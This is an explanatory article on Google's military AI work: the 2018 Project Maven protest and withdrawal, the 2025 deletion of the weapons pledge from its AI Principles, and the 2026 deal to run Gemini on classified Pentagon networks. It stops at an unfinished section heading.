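# Google's reversal on military AI, from Project Maven in 2018 to the classified Gemini deal of 2026

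## Background: Google, the Pentagon and Project Maven

In 2018 Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used machine learning to search drone video, after thousands of its employees objected. It then published rules for its AI work, the AI Principles, which included a promise not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped that promise in 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon run Gemini, its main family of AI models, on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

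The main dates:

- 1 June 2018: Google's cloud chief tells staff that the company will not renew its contract for Project Maven, the drone-video project.
- June 2018: Google publishes the AI Principles, with the pledge on weapons.
- 4 February 2025: Google rewrites the AI Principles and removes the pledge.
- July 2025: Google Public Sector, the company's government sales arm, signs a prototype agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million (the 2025 contract).
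- 27 April 2026: the two sides amend that contract to extend Gemini to classified networks (the classified amendment).

People still argue about Google's later decisions by comparing them with Project Maven. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) begins its account of the classified amendment with Maven, when management gave way after an open letter and resignations over a big Pentagon deal. Close to 600 employees signed a new letter in 2026, but management did not yield. Knowing how the Pentagon buys AI and where it runs the systems helps in judging how similar the two episodes are.

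### How the Pentagon buys and runs AI

The Pentagon's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), absorbed most of the older Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had led Maven for a time. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* recounts that the targeting side of Maven went instead to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery from satellites and aircraft, in January 2023. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes these agreements as orders for prototype software agents, built on each company's models, for a range of military tasks.

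The 2025 contract is an other transaction agreement, a deal that the Pentagon makes outside the standard federal procurement rules. Those rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, put standard clauses into contracts. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* gives the example of a clause that obliges a contractor to keep working during a dispute with the government. In an other transaction agreement, the Pentagon and the company negotiate most of the terms themselves, so limits on use can depend on whether the vendor wants them and has the bargaining power to get them. These agreements are also less visible to the public. Poulson points out that the government's user-friendly spending website lists contracts made under the standard rules, while other transactions appear only in an older database.

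The Pentagon keeps its classified networks, which hold secret material, physically separate from the unclassified networks it uses for everyday work. Engineers call this separation an air gap. GeekWire explains that on an ordinary commercial cloud, one customer's work can run on the same server as another's, which military and intelligence agencies will not accept for sensitive material. But a company cannot monitor what the military does with a model installed behind an air gap. This was the main argument of the Google employees who wrote to management in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

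At the time of Maven, Amazon and Microsoft offered cloud services for classified data but Google did not, according to Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google held a "Moderate" rating in the federal security programme for cloud services, while both rivals had products with the "High" rating, which qualifies companies for more contracts, according to Engadget's *Google staff reportedly refused to work on government security tool* (2018).

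Gemini is also a different kind of product from anything Google supplied in 2018. It is a family of large language models, built by the company's research unit Google DeepMind, that take in text, images and other material and produce answers, summaries, plans or computer code on request. Unlike the Maven software, which looked for objects on a fixed list, Gemini can be used for many tasks. One officer can use it to draft a supply memo and another to compare surveillance reports. A seller therefore cannot tell from the product what the buyer will do with it, and any limits on use have to come from the contract, from safety filters (settings and checks that make a model refuse certain requests) or from the law. Present models also have physical limits. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that they are too slow and too large to run inside a drone.

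### What Project Maven did

The Pentagon started Project Maven because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could review. A single drone in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS) could produce many terabytes a day, according to Allen (2017), who profiled the project in its first year. Analysts watched the video on screens, counted cars and people, and typed the counts into spreadsheets. Nobody looked at most of the footage. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, later said that three seven-person teams working constantly could get through about 15 percent of it.

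Robert Work set up the project on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He first assigned the team to "augment or automate" the handling of video from small and medium-altitude drones, and told it to fit new algorithms into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, had already paid a startup $120,000 for a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This detail comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 history of the project, as reported in Kraus's review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026).

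The Pentagon chose drone video partly because it looked safe. Allen writes that outside experts had advised it to start with a narrow, data-rich problem where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Work described the choice similarly in June 2018. "We picked what we considered to be the absolute least objectionable thing," he said in remarks quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*.

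The first step was to label images, because a neural network learns to recognise a truck from pictures that people have already marked as showing one. People marked more than 150,000 images by hand for Maven's first training sets, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. Engineers then trained the network by adjusting its internal values until its outputs matched the human labels. The immediate aim was to recognise 38 classes of object, as Cukor explained in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

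In the field, the computers that received a drone's video ran the trained model on it. The model drew a box around each object, assigned it a class (a person, a car, a type of building) and followed it as it moved. A Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then worked out the object's coordinates and showed it on a map, which analysts had previously done by hand. The analyst checked the result and corrected mistakes, which helped improve the next version. The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days during its first deployment, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017).

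Maven was a rough tool in 2018, though accounts of its accuracy differ. Government Executive reported that the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time at first, and around 80 percent a little over a week later. According to Manson's interviews, as Kraus reports them, special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. Even after it began to give them some help, more than half of its detections were wrong, although during one live raid it spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. The higher figures come from the project's own early trials, when its leaders wanted to show results, and the two accounts may concern different sites.

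Maven could feed targeting, because finding and following objects is an early part of the work that leads to a strike. Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not select targets "any time soon", and in the system he described a person reviewed what the model flagged. After a roadside bomb went off, Allen explains, analysts could rewind the drone video to see who had planted it and where that person had come from. The same footage can help a commander decide whether somebody is taking a direct part in hostilities, and so whether the laws of war permit an attack on that person. A tool that boxes a figure, tracks it between buildings and supplies map coordinates speeds up each of those judgements, even if a person makes every one. "I fully agree that it might wind up with us taking a shot," Work conceded, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Defense Official ‘Alarmed’ About Google Retreat From AI Plan*.

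Later events support his view. Toh and Ayoub write that the military has used capabilities from Maven to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. Kraus describes an Army corps that used it to pass Ukraine as many as 267 potential targets in one day, and an officer who approved the algorithm's suggestions with a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." By then other companies' software had replaced Google's. The employees who predicted this use of Maven were right, but these accounts are not evidence that Google's own code ever identified a target.

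### Google's share of the work

Google joined Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, the Virginia company that held the prime contract. This arrangement helped keep Google's name out of public view. Most of what the public knows about the deal comes from emails among Google's sales team and executives, which The Intercept obtained for *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018).

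Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, told colleagues by email that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later told uneasy employees that the contract was "only" for $9 million. There is no explanation in the emails for her lower figure. Black also expected spending to grow: "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year."

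The Intercept read that sentence as a forecast of Google's own revenue, and most later accounts repeat that reading. But "spend" could equally mean the Pentagon's annual budget for Maven, which Google would have shared with others. A budget of that size was plausible. In December 2017 Allen had put the project's cost at about $70 million, and a month after the news of Google's role broke, the Pentagon added $100 million. Google's sales staff plainly expected to earn more than the initial $15 million, but $250 million a year is best taken as an upper estimate of what they hoped for.

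Maven mattered to Google mainly because it could lead to larger Pentagon contracts. Black called it "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, which The Intercept took to mean the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, which the Pentagon had just announced at $10 billion over ten years. Black also reported that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's cloud security certification, and called this "priceless". The faster certification was valuable because Google's rivals already had the higher security rating.

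The same emails show that executives worried about publicity months before any protest. The contract barred press releases without mutual consent. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned that military AI was "red meat to the media" and urged colleagues to protect the company's image of humane AI. Black expected the news to come out eventually and preferred to release it on Google's own terms, but Google never announced the contract.

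When the story broke, a Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was providing TensorFlow to help recognise objects in unclassified data, and that the technology was for "non-offensive uses only". TensorFlow is a set of machine-learning tools that Google gives away, so on this account the Pentagon could have used it without Google's help. An internal timeline that The Intercept obtained suggests Google had a larger role. The Pentagon was paying for Google's engineers to build a product, even if they built it with free software. Google staff visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would test the product. Engineers worked with the military on its user interface, and their plans covered detection, classification and limited tracking, with harder uses in mind for later.

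### The letter and the resignations

Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air gap feature that the company needed to compete for sensitive military contracts. Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections and said that the company would postpone the feature, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Colleagues nicknamed the engineers the Group of Nine. Current and former employees quoted in the Gulf Times called their refusal a catalyst for the larger protest.

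News of Maven spread on an internal mailing list in late February, and Gizmodo published it in early March. Greene defended the project at a staff meeting, assuring employees that the technology would not operate or fly drones and would not be used to launch weapons. In early April employees replied with an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduces the letter in full.

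The letter begins, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Its signers asked Pichai to cancel the project immediately and to have Google draft, publish and enforce a policy "stating that neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

The signers spent most of the one-page letter answering objections. They wrote that Greene's assurances ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with the tasks she had excluded. Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, but the signers answered that Google had more to lose, because billions of people used its products and because its motto was "don't be evil". They refused to pass moral responsibility for their technology on to third parties. They also argued that Maven would do lasting damage to Google's brand and its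 ability to compete for talent. That argument was probably familiar to executives, who had worried about "red meat" the previous September.

Reports in April put the number of signatures at about 3,100, and by mid-May Gizmodo (2018) counted nearly 4,000. A person familiar with the matter put the total above 4,600 at the start of June, according to Firstpost. About a dozen employees resigned in protest (Firstpost's source said at least 13), which Gizmodo called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do work with lethal consequences. Others had lost patience with executives who they thought had become less open and less willing to listen. "I wasn't happy just voicing my concerns internally," one of them told Gizmodo.

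Management held its position through April and May. Google said that the software flagged images for human review, saved lives and spared people tedious work. Greene hosted sessions where supporters and opponents of Maven spoke. Staff had heard that a policy on military uses of machine learning was a few weeks away, but it had not appeared by mid-May. According to Gizmodo, Google was still a leading contender for JEDI at the time.

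The employees also had support from outside Google. ICRAC, a committee of researchers on robot weapons, published an *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* that endorsed the staff's demands, and more than 700 academics eventually signed it. Asaro, a philosopher of technology, asked whether a company with intimate access to the lives of billions of people around the world should strengthen one country's military. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that seeks a ban on autonomous weapons, had reminded Google in a March letter that Pichai had told the World Economic Forum in January that "countries need to demilitarize AI". Other critics distrusted the technology more than the military. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, told Data Center Knowledge that he would not trust any software with mission-critical decisions, and he placed Maven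 in an ethical "gray area" because the public did not know how the military would use it.

### The decision of 1 June 2018

Greene told a Friday morning meeting of the cloud division on 1 June that Google would keep working on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019 and would not seek another. Several people with knowledge of the decision told The Intercept (2018) that Google had made no promise to refuse other military AI contracts. Greene said that Google would not choose to take on Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had accepted the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes her remarks as three people relayed them to Gizmodo.

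The signers did not get the immediate cancellation they had asked for. Trope thinks that Google probably had no right to cancel. If the standard procurement rules applied, the disputes clause would have required Google to keep working, and quitting would have gone into the performance file that officials consult before awarding contracts. His analysis treats Google as the prime contractor, but Google was a subcontractor and owed its duties to ECS Federal under terms that nobody has published. Even so, letting the contract expire in nine months was far less damaging to Google than breaking it would have been.

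The protest led Google's own engineers to stop building the system, but Project Maven kept using Google's technology after Google left. In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over and would run some of the work on Google's basic cloud computing service, according to an email obtained by The Intercept (2019). Kraus, citing Manson's book, adds that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and that the Maven team continued to use them afterwards while the new company maintained them. That stopped in early 2020, when Apple bought the new company and ended its Maven work.

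Even so, the result was rare, and Greene's remark is the best evidence that the protest produced it, because she ran the business that gave up the follow-on work and she blamed the backlash. But "backlash" covers the press, the academics and the fear of losing recruits as well as the petition, and their effects can't be measured separately from a single episode. It is also hard to say how much pressure Google would have withstood for a larger contract. It could still collect its share of the existing deal by working until the contract ran out. It gave up a renewal and the larger income that its sales staff hoped would follow.

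The Group of Nine may be a more telling case than the petition. Its nine engineers delayed a product by declining to build it, while thousands of signatures took two months to move management. People who can withhold their work have power that petitioners lack, but only while they are hard to replace. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven (and is not the Nolan who interviewed her), says that layoffs have since weakened that position. She also says that Google learned from 2018 and closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees had used to organise. If she is right, the success of the first protest made a second one harder, and the Maven case is a poor guide to what staff could do in 2026.

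### The case against leaving

Work, who had left the Pentagon in 2017, became the best-known critic of the withdrawal. He told a conference in Washington on 26 June 2018 that he was alarmed, and that Google's employees had created "an enormous moral hazard" for themselves. Economists use the phrase for people who take risks because somebody else bears the consequences. Work seems to have meant that the employees protected their own consciences while soldiers bore the consequences. Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reports him saying that the employees asked what would happen if their work took lives, and asking in reply what would happen if it saved 500 American lives, or 500 lives of allies. He believed that better video analysis could prevent both terrorist attacks and mistaken strikes by US forces, according to Breaking Defense's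 *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018).

Other speakers at the conference also discussed the argument about lives. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge University, said that the measure hides a technology's second- and third-order effects. Christina Monaco, of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, asked how anyone could count the lives saved by an action not taken. Josh Marcuse, who directed the Pentagon's advisory board on innovation, sided with Work, saying he did not want to meet adversaries on "a smart battlefield with a dumb weapon". He added that the Pentagon needed the companies' help to use AI prudently.

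A member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten civilians in a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. The military had not used Maven for that strike, and he argued in a LinkedIn post, which Kraus quotes, that the ten would have lived if nobody had delayed the project. This is hard to establish, because the Pentagon kept Google's algorithms running for months after Google left, and the early versions were wrong more often than they were right. Google's resistance may well have delayed the project, but the claim that this decided the outcome in Kabul is a guess.

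Work also accused Google of inconsistency. Google had opened an AI research centre in China in 2017, and under China's policy of civil-military fusion, he said, the military would use "anything that's going on in that center". He offered no example. If he was right, that is a reason to oppose the China centre, but it doesn't weaken the employees' case against Maven, since a person can consistently oppose both. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, argued more bluntly in 2019 that, between the United States and China, working with the US government was always the ethical decision. Palantir built the platform that became Maven's main product, so Thiel had a financial as well as a principled reason to take that position.

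Another complaint was that a small group of employees had driven the decision. Michael Brown, who headed the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for dealing with technology companies, said in 2021 that Google's leaders had been "caught flat-footed" by a well-organised group, which he said was outnumbered by veterans and their families at the company. Fortune (2021) reported the remark when Google was bidding for a new Pentagon cloud contract. Brown wanted Google to work with the Pentagon and could not know how many employees supported the protest, but he identified a real weakness in its claim to speak for the staff, because nobody had polled those who didn't sign the petition.

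In the short run, the withdrawal shook the Pentagon more than it slowed it. The Center for Public Integrity, drawing on internal documents and interviews, described a department "reeling" and lacking a plan to win over Silicon Valley. By December 2019, 60 companies had applied for the Defense Innovation Unit's latest AI project, according to the unit's head. Google had never stopped looking for military work. Its representatives handed out sales sheets at a special-operations trade show in Tampa in May 2018, while people were still signing the petition. In a March 2019 email, Walker listed cybersecurity, search and rescue, training and health care as areas that the company was still exploring with the military. Pichai had written that Google was not developing AI for use in weapons but would continue working with governments and the military "in many other areas".

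## What Google's published principles said in 2018 and in 2025

Google published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene told her staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract. Google set out seven objectives for its AI work, such as being socially beneficial, testing for safety and being accountable to people, and listed four kinds of application that it would not "design or deploy". It called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

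Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", Google ruled out:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks);
- weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury;
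- technologies that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Only the weapons item comes close to a flat ban. The item on overall harm requires weighing benefits against risks. The surveillance item permits surveillance that respects international norms, but Google did not say which norms. The item on law and human rights depends on a technology's purpose, so it would not obviously cover a product with a lawful purpose that a customer used unlawfully.

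Even the weapons item left room for argument, as Maven shows. The main purpose of Maven's software, which drew boxes around people in drone video, was to analyse the video. Whether it "directly" facilitated injury depends on how many human decisions came between the box and a strike. Google could have argued that Maven complied with the new rules, but the employees who signed the open letter would have disagreed. They had asked Google to promise never to build "warfare technology", a broader category than weapons. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out the vagueness on the day the principles were published.

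Google also wrote the text to allow continued military business. It said it would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and promised to "actively look for more ways" to help. A contract to supply the Pentagon with an office assistant would not have violated any of the four items.

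### What Google removed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the text with a shorter one under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The new *AI Principles* no longer list applications that Google will not pursue, and do not contain the words "weapon", "surveillance" or "military". A copy from 2024 still described the principles as work to "establish specific application areas we will not pursue".

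Google did not draw attention to the removal. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new text in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. The post covers the company's annual report on responsible AI and an update to its safety framework for advanced models before it turns to the AI Principles, and it does not mention weapons or the deleted list. Bloomberg reported the deletion after seeing screenshots of the earlier page, in an article The Boston Globe ran as *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Fortune (2025).

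| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | No mention |
| Surveillance | No technology for surveillance that violates international norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" those principles |
| Benefits and risks | Benefits must substantially exceed risks, and weapons are excluded in any case | Benefits must substantially outweigh foreseeable risks, with no exclusions |
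| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Checks after release | Monitoring "in appropriate cases" | "Rigorous" testing, monitoring and safeguards |
| Military work | Examples of permitted work | No mention |

Most of the 2025 text is similar to passages in the 2018 version, in which Google promised human control, respect for international law and a comparison of benefits with risks. The main change in 2025 was that Google deleted the two items that named particular uses.

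The wording on international law also became weaker. In 2018 Google said it would not build technology whose purpose broke that law. In 2025 it promised "appropriate" oversight to align its AI with "user goals" and "social responsibility" as well as with accepted principles of law and human rights. A military user's goals may conflict with human rights, and Google did not say which would take priority. It also did not define "appropriate" oversight, which could mean that a person approves every attack or that an official reviews the system once a year. ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, recorded the 2025 sentence on Google's site on 24 September 2026, after the classified amendment.

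### A ban compared with a case-by-case weighing

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which settle a question in advance, and standards, which leave it to someone's judgement when a case comes up. To apply a rule such as "no weapons", a reviewer has to establish what the product is for, and an employee or a journalist can check the answer. Under a standard such as "benefits must substantially outweigh risks", the reviewer has to estimate both and decide how large a margin is "substantial". Outsiders can disagree with the result, but they can hardly prove that Google broke its word, because Google decides how much weight each consideration gets.

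Standards do have some advantages over bans. Few people object to a system that shoots down incoming missiles, but it is a weapon, so to approve one under the 2018 text, Google's reviewers would have had to argue that the ban did not cover it. A ban can also miss harmful products that it doesn't list. A tool for sorting intercepted messages is not a weapon, but it can lead to the wrong person being killed, and a careful weighing of risks and benefits could account for that.

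But Google can't weigh benefits and risks carefully without information about the use. Suppose an analyst on a classified network asks Gemini to compare a list of names with location records and pick out suspects. To judge the risk, Google would need to know who is on the list, how often the model makes mistakes with such records, whether anybody checks the output, and what happens to the people it picks out. Google gets none of this information on an air-gapped network. It can weigh benefits and risks only once, before it signs, for every lawful use together, including uses nobody has thought of yet. Google also couldn't do the "monitoring" it promised in 2025, since only the military could monitor use on such a network.

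A vendor cannot detect violations of a ban across an air gap either. But if the ban is written into a contract, the customer knows beforehand what it may not do, and a violation that comes to light later is unambiguous. A ban can therefore have some effect without monitoring, if the customer respects contracts. A vendor's private weighing of benefits and risks has no such effect, because it places no duty on the customer.

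Employees who opposed the classified amendment concluded that Google should refuse all classified work, which they called "the only way to guarantee" that the company would not be associated with such harms. Sofia Liguori, an AI research engineer at Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to staff concerns by encouraging employees to trust its leaders. "But it's all left very broad," she said, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

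It is less clear that the 2018 text would have prevented the classified amendment. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people, and Google could have said it was supplying a general tool. But the ban also covered a technology's "implementation", and under the seventh objective Google had promised to evaluate likely uses, including how easily someone could adapt a product for harmful use. Executives would have had to explain publicly how a licence for any lawful purpose was compatible with a promise not to deploy AI for weapons, which they no longer had to do after February 2025.

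### The reasons that Google gave

Hassabis and Manyika wrote that since 2018 AI had gone from a niche research topic to a technology as pervasive as mobile phones, used by billions of people. They said governments and standards bodies, including the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, had published frameworks that companies could follow. They also pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI. "We believe democracies should lead in AI development," they wrote, and they wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security".

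They added that Google would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on "general purpose, widely-available technology". Google's 2018 list of factors to consider had already included how unique a technology was and whether Google was supplying a general tool or a custom system.

Hassabis explained the distinction ten days later in an interview, Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that Chinese, Western, open-source and proprietary models were all now available, and that much of the technology was "commoditized". This implies that a refusal by Google would prevent little, because a military could get a similar model elsewhere. He also said that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely suited.

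The argument that AI is a commodity technology has some force for older or smaller models, but less for Google's best ones, which are proprietary. Hassabis himself told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that open models were "maybe not quite as good" as the top proprietary systems. Even if many others use the technology, a company can still keep a promise like the one Google made in 2018 not to apply AI to weapons.

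Hassabis's examples are also a poor match for the change. He told Axios that Google could help defend against cyber and biological attacks that use AI, and he mentioned cyber defence and biosecurity again in the interview with Perrigo. Google did not need to delete anything to do that work, because the 2018 principles listed cybersecurity as permitted military work and defence against biological attack would not have fallen under any of the four prohibited items. The case for helping democracies supports working with their governments, which Google was already doing, but it does not explain why a company that helps them should stop naming uses it will refuse.

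Human Rights Watch (2025) called the change "stark". It argued that armed forces increasingly use AI that relies on incomplete or faulty data, which raises the risk of harm to civilians. It also argued that such tools make it harder to hold anyone accountable for battlefield decisions, and it expected a "race to the bottom" among companies. A voluntary ban is especially vulnerable to such a race because a company that keeps one loses contracts to competitors without one. Google's defenders can use the same fact to argue that one company's ban achieves little.

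AFP noted that Google posted the new text a few weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Google may have wanted to please the new administration, but it also published its annual report on responsible AI that day, so the timing alone doesn't establish its motive.

### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Hassabis has denied that the revision was a change of principle. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he told Axios in February 2025. In the interview that Perrigo published in TIME that April, he said, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental thing had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

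Hassabis was right about what remained, since both versions weigh benefits against risks and refer to international law and human rights. But for weapons, Google had promised in 2018 to refuse whatever the balance. Calling the weighing the fundamental principle leaves out this one exception. Hassabis did not deny that the text was different. In the same answer he said that "we've updated things recently", partly because of geopolitical uncertainty.

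Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who later resigned, pointed out in Transformer that Hassabis had announced the changes himself, and concluded that "both statements cannot be true." If "principles" means the published AI Principles, Turner is right. Hassabis's earlier remark about values and intent is easier to defend, mainly because nobody outside the company can check it.

Hassabis also told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, although some countries were building them, and that Google had "the right committees" and the right people in senior positions to weigh the trade-offs. The 2025 text does not name a committee or describe a procedure for refusing work, so this assurance depended on who held those positions. Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's CEO in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

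At a DeepMind meeting in January 2026, Tom Lue, a vice president for global affairs, told staff more directly that the company was "leaning more" into national security work. Hassabis said he was comfortable with this, and again named cybersecurity and biosecurity as the areas where it made sense to support democratically elected governments. Business Insider reported the meeting, and TechSpot summarised its report.

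### DeepMind's earlier promises

Perrigo writes that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before it wrote the AI Principles, Hassabis obtained a pledge that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. In the interview, Perrigo described the pledge as part of a signed contract and asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on it for the chance to build human-level AI. Hassabis answered, "No, I don't think so," and did not dispute that the contract had existed.

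The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the condition had an end date, who could enforce it or how it lapsed. It probably became harder to apply after 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and the combined unit built Gemini. A condition on the technology of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, does not clearly cover a product that both groups developed. By 2025, according to Perrigo, Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of several countries, among them the United States and Israel.

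The other commitment is a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, published in July 2018 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. The institute described these as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Signers called on governments to pass laws against such weapons, and promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them until those laws existed. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed as individuals.

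The pledge is narrower than the 2018 weapons ban because it does not cover a weapon that fires only when a person approves the target. It is also broader, since Google had promised only not to design or deploy certain things, while the signers also promised not to "support" anyone else's use of the weapons it covers.

Whether a signer can keep the pledge while building Gemini for the Pentagon depends on what counts as support. A signer can argue that selling a general-purpose model without forbidding autonomous weapons is different from helping to make them. But the signer cannot find out what the customer does on a classified network, and the pledge contains no exception for unknowing support. It also has no enforcement procedure, so each signer has to decide whether they are keeping it. Dean left Google in August 2026. According to Axios, he told The New York Times that being outside a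 public company would give him more freedom to work on scientific discoveries. He has not publicly connected his departure with the pledge.

### Whether the rules ever stopped a bid

Google has twice withdrawn from a large Pentagon competition after some kind of ethical review, once under its 2018 principles and once under the 2025 principles that replaced them.

In October 2018, four months after publishing the AI Principles, Google announced that it would not bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. A spokesperson said that the company "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with the principles, and that parts of the contract went beyond its government certifications. The spokesperson added that Google would have competed for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had divided it among several vendors.

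The certification problem could have been enough to keep Google out, since its rivals already had the higher security ratings. Google would probably have lost the competition, and citing the principles also let it present staying out as a matter of conscience. Its later conduct supports this reading. In 2021, with the 2018 text still in force, Google pursued JEDI's replacement, a contract the Pentagon intended to share among several companies. So the principles did not prevent Google from selling cloud services to the Pentagon once the commercial terms suited it, although they may have influenced its decision in 2018, soon after the Maven protest.

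A company that sells general cloud services or a general AI model does not know everything the customer will do with them. Google gave that uncertainty as a reason to stay out of a cloud contract in 2018, but it accepted at least as much uncertainty in April 2026, when it agreed to supply Gemini for any lawful government purpose on networks it cannot see.

The second case is better evidence that an internal review can stop a project. Early in 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. According to The Next Web, the technology would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into digital instructions for the drones. US Special Operations Command co-led the contest, according to The Defense Post's *Google Steps Back From Pentagon Drone Swarm AI Project After Ethics Review*.

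Google's proposal was among the successful submissions, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, the company told the government it was withdrawing, officially for lack of "resourcing". Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records that mention an internal ethics review before the decision. The review is not public. It may have decided the matter, or it may have added to doubts about staff and cost. But a company would not normally need an ethics review just to save engineers' time, and Google had thought the project worth a proposal only weeks earlier.

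Under the 2018 text, Google might never have submitted that proposal. The decision would have depended on whether the drones carried weapons and whether voice control "directly" facilitated their use. Under the 2025 text, Google could enter the contest first and consider those questions afterwards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal, while it was arguing with the Pentagon over its own red lines.

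Bloomberg reported Google's withdrawal on 28 April 2026, the day after the company signed the classified amendment. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* said that Google would sell the military unrestricted access to Gemini but would not build autonomous weapons technology. The evidence does not fully support the claim about weapons, because Google left only one contest, without publicly stating its reason, and has not restored a rule against such work. Its reviewers could assess the drone project because the Pentagon had described the product and its purpose, but they had no comparable description of what the military would do with Gemini on a classified network.

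## Contract and usage records of Google's unclassified military work

Google had been selling to armed forces for years before it signed the classified amendment. Contract notices, spending databases and papers that the Pentagon released in 2026 cover much of that business. They are fairly good evidence of what Google sold and for how much, but much poorer evidence of how soldiers and officials used it.

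### The return through cloud computing

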